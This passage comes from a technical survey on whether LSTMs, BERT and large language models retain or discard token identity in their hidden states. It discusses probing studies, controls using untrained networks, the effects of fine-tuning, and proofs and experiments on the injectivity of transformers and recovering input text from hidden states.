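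Processing a state can never increase its mutual information with the word, but it can increase the usable information, as decoding a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this only makes existing information easier to use. A later layer can therefore score higher than an earlier one on a word test without any new information about the word.

Usable information also lets us state the discarding hypothesis more precisely. Every practical test estimates usable information for some set of predictors V, so a claim that a network "lost" a word is incomplete unless it specifies V. If only a large nonlinear probe can recover "film", the word's identity is present, but the classifier's output layer, which is linear, can't read it directly. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of V, so a more powerful probe needs more data to give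 a reliable score.

### The untrained control

A low score also needs a baseline for comparison, because narrow layers, gates and context can make words hard to recover in any network, whatever it has learned. Researchers separate the effects of architecture and learning by repeating the measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well each layer's input could be reconstructed in image networks. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the R² started near 1.0 in seven of the nine architectures and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. They then replaced each layer's weights with random ones, while giving the layer the same inputs as before. Averaged over layers, the trained weights differed from the random ones by between −0.103 and +0.039 in R². The difference was negative in 10 of 13 trained models,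 so training usually made the input slightly harder to recover, but it doesn't explain most of the loss with depth.

The control also changes how to interpret a comparison between tasks. Spiridonov and colleagues trained the same architecture, VGG16, to sort images into 10 classes or 100. The last layer's R² was 0.98 with 10 classes and 0.75 with 100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was 0.124 with the trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The gap therefore came from the inputs that reached each layer, rather than from the layers learning to discard more for the harder task.

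Training can have opposing effects on R² that leave a difference near zero. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave random layers the directions that trained weights respond to, R² rose in 11 of the 13 models. When they copied only how strongly the trained weights amplify different directions, R² fell in all 13. In ResNet50, such effects almost cancelled out, leaving a net difference of −0.003.

### Trained and untrained recurrent networks

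*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) is the best-known use of this control on LSTMs. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on four tasks: translating English into German, predicting the next word, predicting the next sentence, and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, but the largest for translation had 5 million. Most encoders had two bidirectional layers with 500 units in each direction. The untrained network had random weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

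Zhang and Bowman first trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict each word's part of speech from the network's state. With all the labelled data, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the untrained network's first layer and 97.0% on the best language model. With 1% of the data, it reached 74.5% and 94.8%. Giving each word its most common tag scored 81.8% on this smaller set, higher than the probe scored on the untrained states. They suspected that, given enough examples, the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from the untrained states and memorising which tags went with which combinations.

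To check this, they trained the same kind of probe to identify the word a fixed number of positions away. For "I love NLP" and a distance of two, the probe received the hidden state at "NLP" and had to output "I". The possible outputs were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. The probes did worse on every trained LSTM than on the untrained ones. In both trained and untrained LSTMs, the lower layer was better for immediate neighbours, and the upper layer tended to be better for more distant words.

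The random weights help explain why the untrained networks did so well. With 500-component embeddings and weights this small, the typical input to a gate is less than 0.1, so the gates stay close to 0.5 and tanh is almost linear. Each state is then roughly a sum of random projections of the words, in which each earlier word's contribution halves at every step. A probe with enough data can learn to separate the words in such a sum, but training replaces the sum with something less regular.

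None of these networks was an attention classifier or learned from labels, and the probes had to name a neighbouring word rather than the one at the state's own position. A state that loses information about its neighbours might even represent its own word more clearly. The autoencoders with attention reached a perplexity of 1.0, which means that they gave a probability of almost 1 to each correct word when reproducing a sentence. Their hidden states together clearly contained the sentence, yet here too the probes identified neighbouring words less accurately than they did from untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman therefore show that training makes some word information harder for this probe to read, but not that training on labels removes words from a network.

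Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, come closer to that question, because one of their training tasks used labels. In that task, the network classified whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe on its sentence vectors. Each test sentence contained exactly one of 1,000 moderately common words, and the probe had to identify it. They tried three encoders: a bidirectional LSTM that used its last hidden state as the sentence vector, one that took the maximum of each component over all positions, and a convolutional network. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent.

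| Training | LSTM, last state | LSTM, maximum | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 88.8 | 17.1 |
| Implication labels | 47.3 | 87.3 | 29.2 |
| English–French translation | 55.6 | 58.3 | 41.3 |
| Autoencoding | 23.3 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| Producing parse trees | 14.0 | 10.3 | 8.7 |

Training on labels made the words easier to recover in two encoders and slightly harder in the third. The LSTM that took the maximum scored 87.3% when trained on labels and only 58.3% when trained on translation, although translation would seem to need the exact words much more. The network computes the sentence vector from the hidden states, so whatever a probe recovers from the vector must also be in those states. These results are evidence against the idea that training on labels generally makes an LSTM discard words.

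These results do not settle whether sentiment or topic classifiers discard the tokens their task does not need. Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another can depend on almost any noun or verb, so few of the 1,000 test words were irrelevant to the task. The test also measured whether one could tell which word occurred somewhere in the sentence, not which word stood at a given position.

The autoencoder is another reason not to treat a low probe score as proof that the words are missing. It learned to reproduce sentences, yet its vectors scored far below those of an untrained LSTM. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it may store the words in a complex form that their probe can't easily decode.

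### Tutek and Šnajder's measurement

Tutek and Šnajder measured attention classifiers directly, training bidirectional LSTMs on six datasets with two labels each. Two datasets contained film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, and IMDB), one contained world and business news (AG News), and one contained messages about baseball and hockey (20 Newsgroups). The other two contained hospital records, one labelled for diabetes and the other for acute or chronic anemia. They published mutual information for every dataset except diabetes, and only for models with additive attention, in which a small network scores each state.

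For each dataset, the researchers chose 1,000 words and collected up to a million occurrences, recording the embedding and the hidden state each time. They sorted these vectors into 1,000 clusters with k-means and estimated the mutual information between the embedding's cluster and the hidden state's cluster. They did this once with the most frequent words and once with a random sample. They weighted the sample by word frequency raised to the power 3/4 to give rarer words a better chance of being chosen.

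The table compares the plain classifier with three modified ones. The residual model adds each embedding to the LSTM's output. The tied model's training loss penalizes the distance between the state and its embedding, and the masked-word model also learns to predict masked words.

| Dataset and words | Plain | Residual | Tied | Masked-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, frequent | 2.324 | 5.062 | 4.870 | 3.662 |
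| SST, random | 2.435 | 4.289 | 4.216 | 3.808 |
| AG News, frequent | 1.940 | 5.467 | 4.075 | 3.845 |
| AG News, random | 2.078 | 4.518 | 4.177 | 3.980 |
| 20 Newsgroups, frequent | 1.566 | 4.345 | 3.985 | 3.677 |
| 20 Newsgroups, random | 1.828 | 3.843 | 3.784 | 3.458 |
| IMDB, frequent | 2.455 | 4.998 | 5.186 | 3.728 |
| IMDB, random | 2.682 | 4.366 | 4.434 | 3.885 |
| Anemia, frequent | 3.711 | 5.253 | 4.239 | 4.016 |
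| Anemia, random | 3.780 | 4.477 | 3.950 | 3.921 |

Tutek and Šnajder give no unit, but the figures are probably in nats. If the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/r, as is roughly true in English, a distribution over 1,000 words has an entropy of about 5.2 nats, or 7.5 bits. Several of the residual scores are close to 5.2, as expected for a model whose states contain the embedding itself.

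The plain classifier has the lowest score in every row, often by a wide margin. For frequent words it scores 2.32 on SST, against 5.06 for the residual model, and 1.57 on 20 Newsgroups, against 4.35. Tutek and Šnajder infer that the plain classifier was removing a large amount of information about its input. The difference between the models is real, but it doesn't establish that training on labels caused the plain classifier to lose information.

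The table does not include an untrained LSTM. If one scored about 2.3 on SST, the low score would reflect the architecture, and training would have removed nothing that this method can detect. If it scored 4, training would be the likely cause. Zhang and Bowman's results make a higher score for the untrained network conceivable, but their probe could learn to decode complicated states, which k-means cannot do.

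The residual model can't stand in for this control, because each of its states is the embedding plus the LSTM's output. It would score well even if the LSTM's output contained nothing about the current word. The penalty in the tied model has a similar effect, since it pulls each state towards its embedding. The two models' scores show roughly how high the estimate can go, but not how much an ordinary LSTM would retain if training had not interfered.

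The clustering method may also favour the modified models. It uses 1,000 clusters for 1,000 words, an average of one per word, whereas Voita and colleagues used ten per word. If the states for "film" differ widely between favourable and hostile reviews, k-means may separate states by sentiment and group different words together, even when each state still identifies its word. Adding the embedding increases the differences between words, so k-means then groups the states by word.

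It is also unclear whether Tutek and Šnajder clustered the embeddings and the hidden states together or separately. Tutek's thesis describes separate clustering, but its illustration treats a state and an embedding in the same cluster as a match. The original paper also rules out measuring a model whose states have more dimensions than the embeddings, which separate clustering would allow. If the clusters were shared, the method would partly measure how close a state is to its own embedding, as a nearest-neighbour lookup does. The IMDB results suggest that closeness matters, because the tied model scores higher than the residual model even though only the residual model's states contain the embedding.

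Sample size, by contrast, probably makes the gap look too small. The SST training sentences in Tutek's thesis contain only about 117,000 tokens. With 100,000 occurrences and realistic word frequencies, random clusters would give an estimate of about 1.4 nats instead of zero. This error shrinks as clusters match words more closely, so it raises the plain model's score more than the residual model's. A good part of the 2.32 on SST could therefore be an artefact of the small sample.

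The anemia records are less exposed to this error because they contain about 9 million tokens. They also have the highest plain scores in the table, 3.71 and 3.78. These are the longest texts of the five, so the high scores are surprising if an LSTM must lose information about words to store context in long texts. Either that trade-off was unnecessary here or the context varied less from record to record, which would also let the clusters match the words more closely.

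In the thesis, Tutek repeated the measurement with plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, a related gated design, using one to three layers. The distance penalty consistently raised the estimates, while the masked-word objective gave uneven results that varied a lot between runs. Tutek attributes low scores to "vertical information blockage", in which the gates erase the input completely. Scores could also be low if a word were still present but context dominated its state.

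The table is therefore good evidence that the plain classifier's states do not group mainly by word, but weak evidence that the states no longer encode the words. It also does not show how much of the effect comes from training. It would help to test an untrained LSTM with the same embeddings and to train a nonlinear probe to identify the word at each state's own position. If the probe did well on the untrained states but kept failing on the trained ones as its size and training data grew, the case that the classifier discards the words would be much stronger.

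## Token identity in transformers before and after fine-tuning

Unlike an LSTM, a transformer has no gates that could keep a word out of its own hidden state, and its residual connections carry the word's embedding up through the layers. But much of what the layers add to the embedding is context from other positions. Whether a hidden state near the top still identifies its word depends on how fast this context builds up and in which directions.

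### How the embedding fades

*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes a design in which each layer's input is a rescaled sum of the initial token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Suppose a 12-layer network adds two vectors per layer, 24 in total, each as long as the embedding and at right angles to everything before it. The sum is then √25 = 5 times as long as the embedding, and its cosine similarity to the embedding is 0.2.

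BERT rescales the running sum itself after every addition. Under the same assumptions, each rescaling shrinks the embedding's component by a factor of √2, so 1/4,096 of it remains after 24 additions. If the additions are half as long, about 7% remains. Real additions are not all at right angles to the embedding, since attention can also copy information from the word's own position. These figures therefore show only how much the outcome depends on the design and on the size of the additions.

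*TIDE* (2026) treats the fading of token identity as a fault in current language models, which receive the identity only once, at the input. It proposes adding memory blocks that give every layer direct access to the identity. The proposal assumes only that it becomes hard to use in later layers, not that it disappears.

### One architecture, three objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), Voita, Sennrich and Titov tested how the training objective affects token identity. They trained three six-layer networks with the same architecture and starting weights, one to translate English into German, one to predict the next word, and one to restore masked words. All three were trained on the same 5.8 million sentence pairs, but the last two received only the English side. The researchers then used their clustering method to estimate the mutual information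 between tokens and hidden states at each layer.

In the next-word model, information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked-word model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The pattern was the same for English–French, for other amounts of data and for other starting weights.

Voita and colleagues attribute the differences to two roles that a token's state can have. The state may have to predict an output at its own position, and it has to supply information that the network uses to build other tokens' states. In the next-word model, the final state at "film" in "the film was" must predict "was", and the exact noun is only partly useful for that. A translation encoder predicts nothing at individual positions. It passes its states to a decoder, and those states must indicate whether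 the source text had "film" or "plot". In the masked-word model, the state must predict the word at its own position.

In the masked-word model, a position can recover information about its input token from other positions. Processing can't create information, but that limit applies to a whole layer, not to a single position. Some of the recovery is also prediction rather than memory. During training, the model sometimes receives a random word in place of the original. When Voita and colleagues looked only at these positions, information about the random word decreased through the layers while information about the original increased. If the text had "carpet" where "film" belonged, the top layer's state at that position would tend to encode "film". In ordinary text the expected word and the actual word are usually the same, so a high score near the top partly reflects how predictable the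 word was.

Finite samples inflate the estimate considerably here. With 5 million occurrences of 1,000 equally common words, 10,000 random clusters would give about 1 nat instead of 0. But the researchers got very similar curves from a check that didn't use clusters. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 of the word's states with 9,000 states of words that had similar embeddings (for "is", words such as "are", "was" and "were") and counted how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They also found that frequent words change more between layers than rare ones in the next-word and translation models, so both measurements may overstate the loss for the rest of the vocabulary.

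Current language models may not show the same steady decline. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe to identify each input token from its hidden state. The probe's accuracy fell in the middle layers, partly recovered in later ones and fell again near the top.

### Recoverable words in mixed states

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, passed 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through the pretrained 12-layer BERT. They trained a linear map to turn each hidden state back into the vector that entered the network at that position. They then tested the map on held-out sentences by looking up the input vector nearest to its output by cosine similarity. At the last layer, 93% of the lookups were correct. When they looked up the hidden states directly, without the map, the states stayed close to their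 input vectors up to layer 4, and accuracy then fell steadily. The later layers therefore move the information about a token into other directions, but a linear map can still recover most of it.

The lookup chooses only among the tokens of the same input, an average of 58. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time, so 93% is far above chance. But picking one of 58 tokens takes less than 6 bits of information, while picking one of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary takes up to 15. For example, a state that encoded only "plural noun" would be enough to identify the token if the input had one plural noun.

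The 93% also does not measure word identity alone, because position can help the lookup. BERT's input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and an embedding that marks the first or second sentence, so a state that had lost its word but kept its position could still lead to the right vector. Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to earlier work, BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, while the lookup keeps working. However, their texts are mostly pairs of similar sentences, in which a word like "pie" can occur once in each. They count a lookup as correct only if it returns the vector from the state's own position. The word alone can't distinguish the two copies, so the states must keep some information about where they are.

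Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. During pretraining, BERT learns an output layer that maps a final hidden state to a token from the full vocabulary. They applied this layer to the hidden states from every depth, without further training. On film-review sentences, it predicted the correct token more than 80% of the time at the intermediate layers of most models they tried, although it had been trained only on final states.

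The larger BERT did noticeably worse, especially in its lower layers. Kao and colleagues point out that it has the same residual connections, so these can't be the whole explanation. Some errors also come from common word pairings. In "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", several layers gave "was" for the apostrophe, presumably because "it was" is so common.

These results seem hard to square with how strongly the layers mix their inputs. Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing by the gradient of a hidden state e_j with respect to each input vector x_i, which shows how much the state responds to a small change in that input. They divided its size by the total for all inputs:

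c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

| After layer | Median contribution of the state's own token | States with a larger contribution from another token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A contribution of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. Contribution also measures influence, and a token with little influence can still be easy to recover. Suppose a state has two components, (9c, x), where c is 1 or −1 depending on the context and x is 1 or −1 depending on the word. The word's contribution is 1/(9 + 1) = 10%, yet the sign of the second component always identifies it. Brunner and colleagues' figures imply that such cases are common. At the last layer, another token contributes more in 30% of the states, but the lookup fails for only 7%, so it succeeds in at least 23% of the states even though another token contributes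 more.

A token that contributes heavily to a hidden state may still not be recoverable from it. For example, a state that encodes only whether its word is positive or negative may depend entirely on that word and still not distinguish "good" from "fine". The gradient measure would therefore not detect the kind of discarding that Tutek and Šnajder suspected.

### Token identity after fine-tuning

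None of these results comes from a network trained to classify. The output layer of a BERT classifier usually receives only the classification token, so the loss sends no gradient through the words' own final states. Fine-tuning still changes those states, because it adjusts the last layer's weights to suit the classification token, and that layer applies the same weights at every position. The words' states one layer lower do affect the classification, because the last attention step combines them into the classification token's state. Interpreting a heat map of that step therefore depends on what the words' states contain after layer 11, not after layer 12.

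Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They used an untrained lookup that matched each state with the states one layer below. At the last layer, fine-tuning made matching by L2 (straight-line) distance much less accurate but had little effect on matching by cosine.

This result would be expected if fine-tuning mainly changed the vectors' lengths. Suppose two words have the states (1, 0) and (3, 1) after layer 11, and the last layer triples the first to (3, 0). By L2 distance, its nearest layer 11 state is now the other word's, (3, 1), but by cosine the best match is still (1, 0). Brunner and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning affects token identity in the last layers only slightly. Their test supports this for one layer at a time, but it doesn't compare the fine-tuned states with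 the original words, and small losses at successive layers could add up.

Kao and colleagues compared how accurately tokens could be decoded from BERT before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: classifying sentiment on SST, which Tutek and Šnajder also used, labelling whether one sentence implies another, and answering questions about a passage. In all three, fine-tuning changed the accuracy only in the last few layers. So learning sentiment labels did not make words harder to decode in most of BERT, even though many words have no bearing on sentiment. The result doesn't carry over to an LSTM that learns from labels alone, without pretraining.

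In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states of a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, using cosine similarity and no trained map. In a hostile review that ends by saying someone "should be ashamed", the hidden state at "ashamed" was closest to that word's own embedding up to layer 9. At layer 10, the word's embedding ranked second, behind that of the sentence-separator token, and at layers 11 and 12 it was no longer among the five nearest. At the last layer, "scenery" was the nearest word for dozens of positions in the review.

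Conti and colleagues attribute the poor identifiability at the top to fine-tuning, but their example doesn't establish this. They did not run the same lookup on BERT before fine-tuning, and Brunner and colleagues' untrained lookup also lost accuracy with depth in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Conti and colleagues also replaced single tokens in 500 reviews with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and measured how far the hidden states moved. The average shift grew from layer to layer and shrank only at the last one. The deeper layers therefore still responded to small changes in wording, although the size of the shift also depends on the scale of the vectors.

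The repeated "scenery" suggests that the states shared a large component. If the same vector is added to every state, an untrained lookup can return the word closest to that vector, even when the rest of each state identifies its own word perfectly. Subtracting the average state before the lookup would show whether this happened.

Other studies find this kind of similarity. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) reports an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between the tokens of a text at the last layer of ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT. *Alleviating Over-smoothing for Unsupervised Sentence Representation* (2023) gives a similar figure for SimCSE, a model that produces vectors for whole sentences. This similarity does not support the 2022 paper's conclusion that the individual tokens are no longer distinguishable, just as high conicity does not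 show a loss of words. If each token's vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a vector of length 1 for its word, all at right angles, the cosine similarity between different words is 9/10, even though each word still has its own vector.

Training on labels may increase this similarity. *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation* (2022) fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives on five sentence-classification tasks and found that token states tended to be more similar on tasks with larger training sets. The tasks also differed in subject and difficulty, so the amount of training is only one possible cause. Training on samples of different sizes from a single dataset would isolate its effect.

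### Moved or lost

Neither Kao and colleagues nor Conti and colleagues trained a new probe on the fine-tuned states, so those states may still encode the words their methods failed to find, but in a different way.

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) separated these possibilities for a different property, the semantic class of a word in context. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". The researchers trained probes for 34 such classes on pretrained BERT, and at layer 11 the probes reached an F1 score of 0.835 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). After they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, the same probes scored 0.072. New probes trained on the fine-tuned states scored 0.735, which recovers 87% of the drop. With only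 the old probes, a researcher would have concluded that nearly all the information was gone.

Fine-tuning on sentiment or paraphrase labels changed the states less than fine-tuning on part-of-speech labels. With new probes, the scores fell very slightly after sentiment training and rose slightly after paraphrase training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these two tasks change the states less because their output layer receives only the classification token, whereas part-of-speech labelling uses the state of every word. An attention classifier on top of BERT's word states would resemble part-of-speech labelling in this respect, because its loss would reach every position with a nonzero weight.

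A semantic class is much coarser than a word, so these probes can't show whether "film" and "movie" remain distinct. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) has the same limitation. Its probes test for eight linguistic properties, including parts of speech, names and grammatical relations. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for implication or contradiction, the part-of-speech score fell 0.17 points from 97.53. The largest drop was 2.18 points, for phrase structure. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves most of this information even if the classifier doesn't use it.

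They also measured how much the states changed overall by computing the cosine similarities among 5,000 token states in each model and correlating the two sets. On Wikipedia sentences, the model fine-tuned on MNLI still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original at the second-to-last layer. The change was significantly larger on MNLI's own sentences. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews and other tasks but ran their probes on Wikipedia text, so the loss on the reviews themselves could be greater than they measured.

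In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) fine-tuned BERT on IMDB reviews, Spotify app reviews and news headlines. The average activations stayed close to the original ones in the early layers and diverged most beyond layer 10. Nadipalli concludes that the last layers largely discard general linguistic features, but averaging removes the differences between individual words, so this comparison cannot show whether those differences survive. After fine-tuning on IMDB, some features in layer 3 responded strongly to "cast", "plot" and "director", which fits poorly with the discarding hypothesis because these words are neutral in a sentiment task.

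In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how fine-tuning rearranges vectors with different labels. One of their tasks sorted questions into 50 types. Before fine-tuning, they needed 162 clusters to group the sentence vectors without mixing types or letting clusters overlap. Afterwards they needed only 51, about one per type. On tasks with a label for each word, fine-tuning pushed groups of vectors with different labels further apart, even where a linear classifier could already separate them. Cross-entropy loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the predictions become more confident. But the groups largely kept their relative positions. Even in the higher layers, the distances between them before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

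Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning made a distinction harder to read when the task's labels ignored it. They trained probes to identify the function of a preposition, such as whether it marks a place or a time, and reached 87.75% accuracy on the original BERT. After they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, a task that gives all prepositions the same label, newly trained probes reached only 83.24%. The distances between the preposition functions shrank in all 40 cases. Because the probes were trained again after fine-tuning, the drop cannot be explained by information merely moving to where an old probe could not read it. The drop was 4.5 percentage points, and it came from a task that trains the state of every word directly.

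## How much of the input large language models retain

The evidence on large language models seems contradictory. According to a theorem, their hidden states keep every token of the input, but decoders trained to rebuild a long text from a single state recover hardly any of it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, almost surely give two different texts different hidden states at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random choice of starting weights. Only the last position's hidden state depends on the whole text, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A function that never gives two different inputs the same output is called injective.

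The theorem also covers words in the middle of a text. The state at "film" in "the film was dull" is the same as the last state of the shorter text "the film", so it differs from the state at "movie" in "the movie was dull". Such a network therefore discards none of its input, in the strict sense of the word.

### How the proof works

Nikolaou and colleagues assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite. The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so any particular set of weights has probability 0. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Softmax, tanh and GELU (a common smooth activation function) meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a corner at 0. Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between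 0 and 1.

Take two different texts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last state of s in a network with weights θ. The squared distance between the two states is

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

D is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. For example, if a network had a single weight w and the two states were tanh(w) and tanh(2w), they would be equal only at w = 0, and a weight drawn from a Gaussian would have probability zero of being exactly 0.

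To show that D is not zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different last states. If the texts end in different tokens, switching off the layers leaves only the embedding and the position in the last state. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. The weights that make this pair collide therefore have zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs, the weights that make at least one pair collide also have zero volume.

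Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still 0 after any finite number of training steps, because a gradient step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but can't flatten a region with volume into one with no volume. An earlier proof, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), covered only randomly initialised networks and the states of all positions taken together.

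This argument does not depend on what the network learns, and it gives no minimum distance between two states. Training could shrink the distance between the states for "film" and "movie" a billionfold without contradicting the theorem.

### How far apart the states are

To measure these distances in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and code and compared the last states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They tested the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families and four other models. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In Phi-4-mini, the distances were 0.014 and 9.02.

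The distances grow with depth mostly because the vectors get longer. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, made similar measurements on Llama and Qwen models and divided the distances by the average length of the states. The scaled distances were roughly constant across layers. They also did not drift during training in a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, so learning to predict the next token did not push the hardest-to-separate texts closer together.

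Texts sampled from the web are easy to tell apart because most of their words differ. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten texts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and again they found no collisions. But the texts in each pair differ only in their last token, whose embedding enters the compared state directly. Changing one word near the start of a long text would be a harder test.

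Von Strauss comes closer to this by measuring distance per changed token, which fell as texts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. However, the pairs were again unrelated texts, which differ at almost every position. Doubling their length roughly doubles the number of changed tokens, which halves the measure if the distance stays the same. The fall is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing a single word.

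*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only near the end have last states that become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. At some length, the gap falls below floating-point resolution. The injectivity theorem assumes exact real numbers, so both results can hold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) treats this collapse as a form of over-mixing and connects it with the large attention weights that many models place on the first token. Such weights would limit mixing whatever the first word was.

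### Rebuilding the text from all its states

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover texts exactly, with an algorithm called SIPIT. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states of one layer at every position. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It then uses the known first token to find the second in the same way, and so on. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, and using gradients to choose promising candidates greatly reduces the number. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

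Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used the same information to search, at each position, for an embedding that reproduced the hidden state. This embedding did not have to belong to a real token, so they then looked for a real token near it. On ten-token web texts, they recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly when they tested up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when they tested up to 10,000 and doubled the number of search steps.

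Most of the remaining errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, while words with more specific content were recovered almost perfectly. SIPIT made no errors on 100 prompts of the same kind, so the states did identify the function words and the search had failed to find them.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for exact hidden states in the networks their theorem covers, but it doesn't follow that any other part of the network can use the information. SIPIT identifies a token by recomputing the hidden state for each candidate and checking for a match, whereas a classifier's output layer only adds up weighted components of the state.

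### Rebuilding the text from one state

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested what a trained decoder could recover from the last token's final state alone. The main experiment used eight-layer transformers with 512-component states and texts of 512 tokens from educational web pages. Badger froze each transformer and trained a decoder, usually of the same size, to produce all 512 tokens from that one vector. The decoder's score is an entropy ratio:

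H_r = 1 − L / L₀

L is the decoder's average cross-entropy per token. L₀ is the cross-entropy from assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is 9.03 nats for Badger's vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0.

| Training of the frozen transformer | Cross-entropy (nats) | Entropy ratio | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
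| None | 6.643 | 0.264 | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 6.214 | 0.31 | 5.01% |
| Autoencoding | 2.935 | 0.624 | 33.5% |

(The formula gives 0.675 for the autoencoder's cross-entropy, so one of the two figures in that row is probably a misprint.)

A decoder can reach a ratio near 0.264 without using the untrained state, because some tokens are much more common than others and it can learn their frequencies. The ratio therefore does not mean that the state held 26% of the text. If the r-th most common of 8,000 tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/r, predicting from frequency alone gives a cross-entropy of about 6.5 nats and a ratio of about 0.28, so the decoder for the untrained transformer was probably doing little more than this. Badger also tested an untrained masked mixer, a design without attention, and the decoder again got exactly 4.67% of the tokens right, which is presumably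 the share of the most common token. Usable information, which measures the improvement over the best prediction possible without the state, would be close to 0 in both cases.

Next-token training lowered the cross-entropy by 0.43 nats per token, so the decoder recovered slightly more after training than before. The gain is about 320 bits over the whole text, compared with the roughly 4,800 bits needed to encode the text from token frequencies alone. It could come from knowing the topic, since a text about cooking is more likely to contain "oven" at every position. This result doesn't support the idea that training removes token information, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the untrained transformer's score was already about as low as it could go.

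Longer training on more data made little difference. Badger repeated the test with BERT large and with small Llama and Qwen models, and the decoders still got only 5% to 6% of the tokens right in 512-token texts. Text length mattered much more. For BERT large, accuracy was 40.2% on 16-token texts and 11.6% on 64-token texts. Accuracy rose to 72.3% on 16-token passages from mathematical web pages, which are less varied.

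*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that a single optimised input vector can hold enough information for a frozen language model to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the limit depends on the model used to decode the vector. However, these vectors were optimised so that a model could reproduce the tokens, and next-token training does not optimise hidden states for this.

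The same difference limits Badger's check on the method. Badger trained a new decoder on a frozen autoencoder to see whether it would recover information known to be there. The new decoder got 33.5% of the tokens right, compared with 43.3% for an autoencoder trained together with its decoder, so the method somewhat underestimates the information retained even here. It could underestimate much more for a next-token model, whose states were not trained alongside such a decoder.

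### Distinct states that are hard to read

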